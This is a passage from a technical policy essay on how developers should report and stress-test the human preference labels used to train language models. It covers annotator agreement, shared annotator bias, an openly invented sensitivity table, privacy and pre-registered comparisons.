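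The developer should then explain how it processed the labels before training. Anthropic and Meta both recorded how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, while Meta trained its Llama 2 reward model to leave a wider gap between the answers' scores when the preference was stronger. The report should state how the developer aggregated labels and handled ties, and how many pairs it removed at each step, broken down by topic. A filter that removes 5% of all pairs might remove half of those about abortion.

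Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for reports on LLM judges to state the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, how the judge's context was handled, and how its verdicts were validated. Reports should also state the order of the answers and the output format, since both strongly affected verdicts in Jha's tests.

### Level two: measure how stable the labels are

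At the second level, developers would first report agreement between annotators for each topic, before and after filtering. An average over all topics can hide an even split on the contested ones, and strict filters can produce a high kappa even from random labels.

Measuring how consistent each annotator is requires planning, because the developer has to show people the same items again. Suppose 50 annotators give 200 labels each, and ten of each person's labels repeat items from an earlier session. The repeats use 5% of the labelling budget and produce 500 repeated judgments. If people match their earlier choice 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 points, allowing for a modest correlation between labels from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues would also include reworded versions of some items, randomise the order of items, and ask several questions about each concept to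 find out whether people understand it differently.

Every label should carry an anonymous annotator number. Without one, nobody can calculate a margin of error that accounts for the clustering of labels by person, which tripled the margin in the earlier example. Some items also need labels from more than one annotator. Jha looked for datasets on which to compare annotator pools and found two of four, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, unusable. Jha attributes both failures to missing annotator identities. The version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined did have only aggregated scores, but by Jha's own account PRISM was unusable because no two people had judged the same item.

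Even perfect records from one pool can't reveal a bias that everyone in it shares. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator $k$ has a personal leaning $\theta_k$ towards some feature of an answer, such as flattery:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

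Here $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. If we raise the score $r$ of every flattering answer by some amount $c$ and lower every annotator's leaning by the same $c$, the two changes cancel and every predicted label stays the same. We therefore can't use the data to distinguish a pool of annotators who like flattery too much from a world in which flattering answers really are better. We can use it only to tell whether one annotator likes flattery more than another, and only if shared comparisons link the two, directly or through other annotators.

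A bias shared by annotators can greatly change a model's behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour answers signed with certain kinds of name. The starting model used the favoured and unfavoured names equally often, but after ordinary DPO it used the favoured ones 96% of the time. This shared bias would have raised the annotators' score on a measure of agreement. The researchers' correction removed 81 to 95% of the shift, but only because they specified which feature to correct and kept the starting model's rate as the standard. They call the choice of standard a normative decision, which can't be settled from the labels.

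Finding a shared bias without knowing in advance what to look for takes a second pool that doesn't share it.

### Level three: show what changes in the model

A sensitivity table lists the labelling choices a developer could have made differently and shows how each alternative changes the trained model's behaviour. The developer and numbers in the example below are invented. The developer trained a model five times on the original labels and five times under each of six alternatives. The first row gives the original averages in percent, and the other rows give the changes from those averages in percentage points.

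| Invented example | Overall win rate | Refuses questions on physical discipline | Refuses questions on recreational drugs | Supports more immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Change that seeds could explain | ±1.2 | ±2.5 | ±2.5 | ±3.1 |
| Same labels, five new seeds | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| New pool, recruited the same way | −0.4 | +3.0 | −1.9 | +2.2 |
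| New pool, recruited in another country | −0.6 | −12.0 | +9.0 | −4.5 |
| Majority vote instead of all labels | +0.5 | +5.0 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| Same annotators and rubric, labelled again | −0.1 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Same annotators, paraphrased rubric | +0.2 | −1.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

The second row comes from the spread between single runs. If that spread has a standard deviation of $s$, two averages of five runs will differ by less than

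$$1.96\,s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.24\,s$$

about 95% of the time when nothing but the seed has changed. For refusals the invented $s$ is 2 points, which gives a limit of 2.5.

With new seeds, every change is within its limit, as it should be. A large change would have meant that the developer had underestimated seed variation.

With a new pool of annotators recruited the same way, refusals on physical discipline rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than variation between random seeds would explain. Perhaps a few annotators in one of the pools felt strongly about smacking dogs. The rise could also be a false alarm, since about one of the table's 24 changes should exceed its limit by chance.

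With a pool of annotators from another country, the model refuses 48% of questions about physical discipline instead of 60%, and 44% of questions about drugs instead of 35%. Both changes are far larger than those from new seeds or from an ordinary new pool. The 4.5-point fall in support for immigration is harder to interpret. It exceeds the seed limit, but the ordinary new pool raised support by 2.2 points, so two pools recruited alike might differ by this much. Training on random halves of the original pool would better estimate that variation without new labels.

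Majority vote uses the same people and labels as before, so seed variation is the right comparison. The 5.0-point rise on physical discipline is twice the limit. In theory, majority vote would move the result in this direction if a modest majority favoured refusing. The developer could undo this effect without hiring anyone.

**Labelling again.** No result changed by more than its limit. This row is the control for the paraphrase, because people who label the same items twice change some of their answers even when the rubric stays the same.

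With a paraphrased rubric, drug-related refusals rose by 4.1 points, whereas relabelling alone had lowered them by 1.5. The new wording was supposed to mean the same thing, so this is the clearest sign in the table of a fault. The developer should find out which phrase annotators read differently and decide which reading it wants.

No change in overall win rate exceeds its limit. A developer who published only the overall win rates could truthfully report that hiring annotators in another country had no measurable effect on quality, and most readers would conclude that it hardly mattered who the annotators were. An overall refusal rate would also mislead them. If half the refusal questions concern discipline and half concern drugs, the rate falls only from 47.5% to 46%, because the large changes on the two topics nearly cancel.

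The developer can see from the table that its hiring of annotators has been deciding how the question about smacking dogs is answered. The table doesn't show which country's annotators were right, but the developer may want to decide the question openly, for example by writing a rule.

### Changing several things at once

The invented table changes one choice at a time. Multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed in the 2010s, instead reruns a study under every reasonable combination of choices. Two pools, two aggregation rules and two rubrics give eight combinations. At five seeds each, that is 40 runs, compared with 35 for the table.

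With the five extra runs, each choice divides the 40 runs into two groups of 20, so the limit for seed variation falls from $1.24\,s$ to $0.62\,s$, or from 2.5 points to 1.2 for refusals. The design would also reveal choices whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, majority voting should magnify the effect of changing the annotator pool when opinion is almost evenly divided, and a table that changes one thing at a time can't show that.

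But the second pool would have to label everything under both rubrics, and the 40 runs include neither an ordinary new pool nor a repeat of the labelling. A reader needs those controls to tell an effect of recruitment or wording from ordinary variation in labels. For a first report, they are probably more useful than the combinations.

### The cost of retraining

A developer could not feasibly train a frontier model 35 times, but it could refit only the reward model, as OpenAI did when it left out groups of InstructGPT's annotators. This would show what training would reward, but not how much the language model would change. The developer may also need more seeds, because reward models varied much more between seeds than DPO models did in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues.

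A developer could also use small language models, as Gaebler and colleagues did for hundreds of such training runs. A small model may respond differently from a large one, so the developer should, if it can, use the full-size model to repeat the experiments that produced the one or two largest effects.

Developers also needn't relabel everything. Movva and colleagues drastically changed a reward model's safety score by reversing 1,000 labels on one kind of request. Relabeling 1,000 pairs on each of three contested topics might therefore be enough for a useful table, though the table would miss any topic nobody thought to test.

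LLM judges could do some of the relabelling. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to check whether this is justified. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 examples. The developer then tests whether the judge's labels are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen person, for instance whether they are as close to the majority's. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one model passed. The test would suit the paraphrase row, but it suits a new pool less well, because a judge that follows one group's majority may not follow another's. At the very least, people from the new group would have to provide the human labels for the test.

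### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed records can reveal annotators' identities. According to Chalkidis, 5% of InstructGPT's annotators identified as non-binary or other. Only 19 people answered that survey, so 5% is one person, whom colleagues could probably recognise. Publishing that person's labels on religion or abortion alongside the demographics would be a serious breach of privacy.

Developers can protect annotators' privacy by publishing demographics only as totals in broad bands and keeping them separate from the individual labels. Where a pool is very small or the topics are sensitive, developers could share the labels only with auditors bound by confidentiality. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that researchers should not respond to calls for more demographic information by collecting personal data they don't need. The sensitivity table contains no individual records, so a developer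 could compare two groups internally and publish only the differences.

Developers can reasonably cite trade secrecy as a reason not to release a whole preference dataset, which is expensive to collect and useful to competitors. That objection is weaker for a table like the one above, because nobody could reconstruct the labels from it. Companies already describe other sensitive practices in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

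IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, including those on human-generated data, so the disclosure is at least possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses that ask for such assurances, and a company competing for consumers may think it has more to lose. If such a company won't publish the details, it could give them to regulators and publish only the table.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

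A developer that designs its own sensitivity table can make its model look stable. It could recruit a second pool much like the first, make only trivial changes to the rubric's wording, or test topics on which everyone agrees. It could also run fewer seeds. With two runs per row instead of five, the limit for refusals in the invented table rises from 2.5 to 3.9 points, and the effect of majority voting starts to look marginal. Developers should therefore publish an interval for every change. If a weak test is reported only as "no significant difference", readers can mistake it for evidence of stability, but an interval such as "between 3 points lower and 5 points higher" shows how little the test ruled out.

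Declaring the comparisons in advance removes much of this freedom. Before collecting any new labels, the developer would deposit a dated plan with an outside body. The plan would list the pools, the aggregation rules, the exact paraphrases, the topics, the number of seeds and the two or three results that matter most. The developer would then have to publish every row, including the unremarkable ones. Naming the main results also limits false alarms, because readers know which of the 24 changes to take most seriously.

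Jha gives a small example of how this helps. The main measure planned for the study of LLM judges used all the items, but the paper's main table covers only items on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. This makes the judges' preference for the crowdworkers' labels look larger. Because Jha says which measure was planned, readers can see that the larger figures come from a different one.

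Jha had also decided to conclude that the choice of pool left the ranking of models unchanged only if the lower end of the confidence interval for Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9. The rankings matched exactly, but the intervals reached down to 0.87 and 0.73, so neither result met this condition, without which the matches would have looked more conclusive than they were.

Jha promises to release the plan once a venue accepts the paper, so readers cannot yet verify its date. A company could exploit the same weakness by running the comparisons privately and then presenting the ones that turned out well as if it had declared them in advance. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing some of the topics and writing the paraphrases after the developer has submitted its plan and fixed its training procedure.
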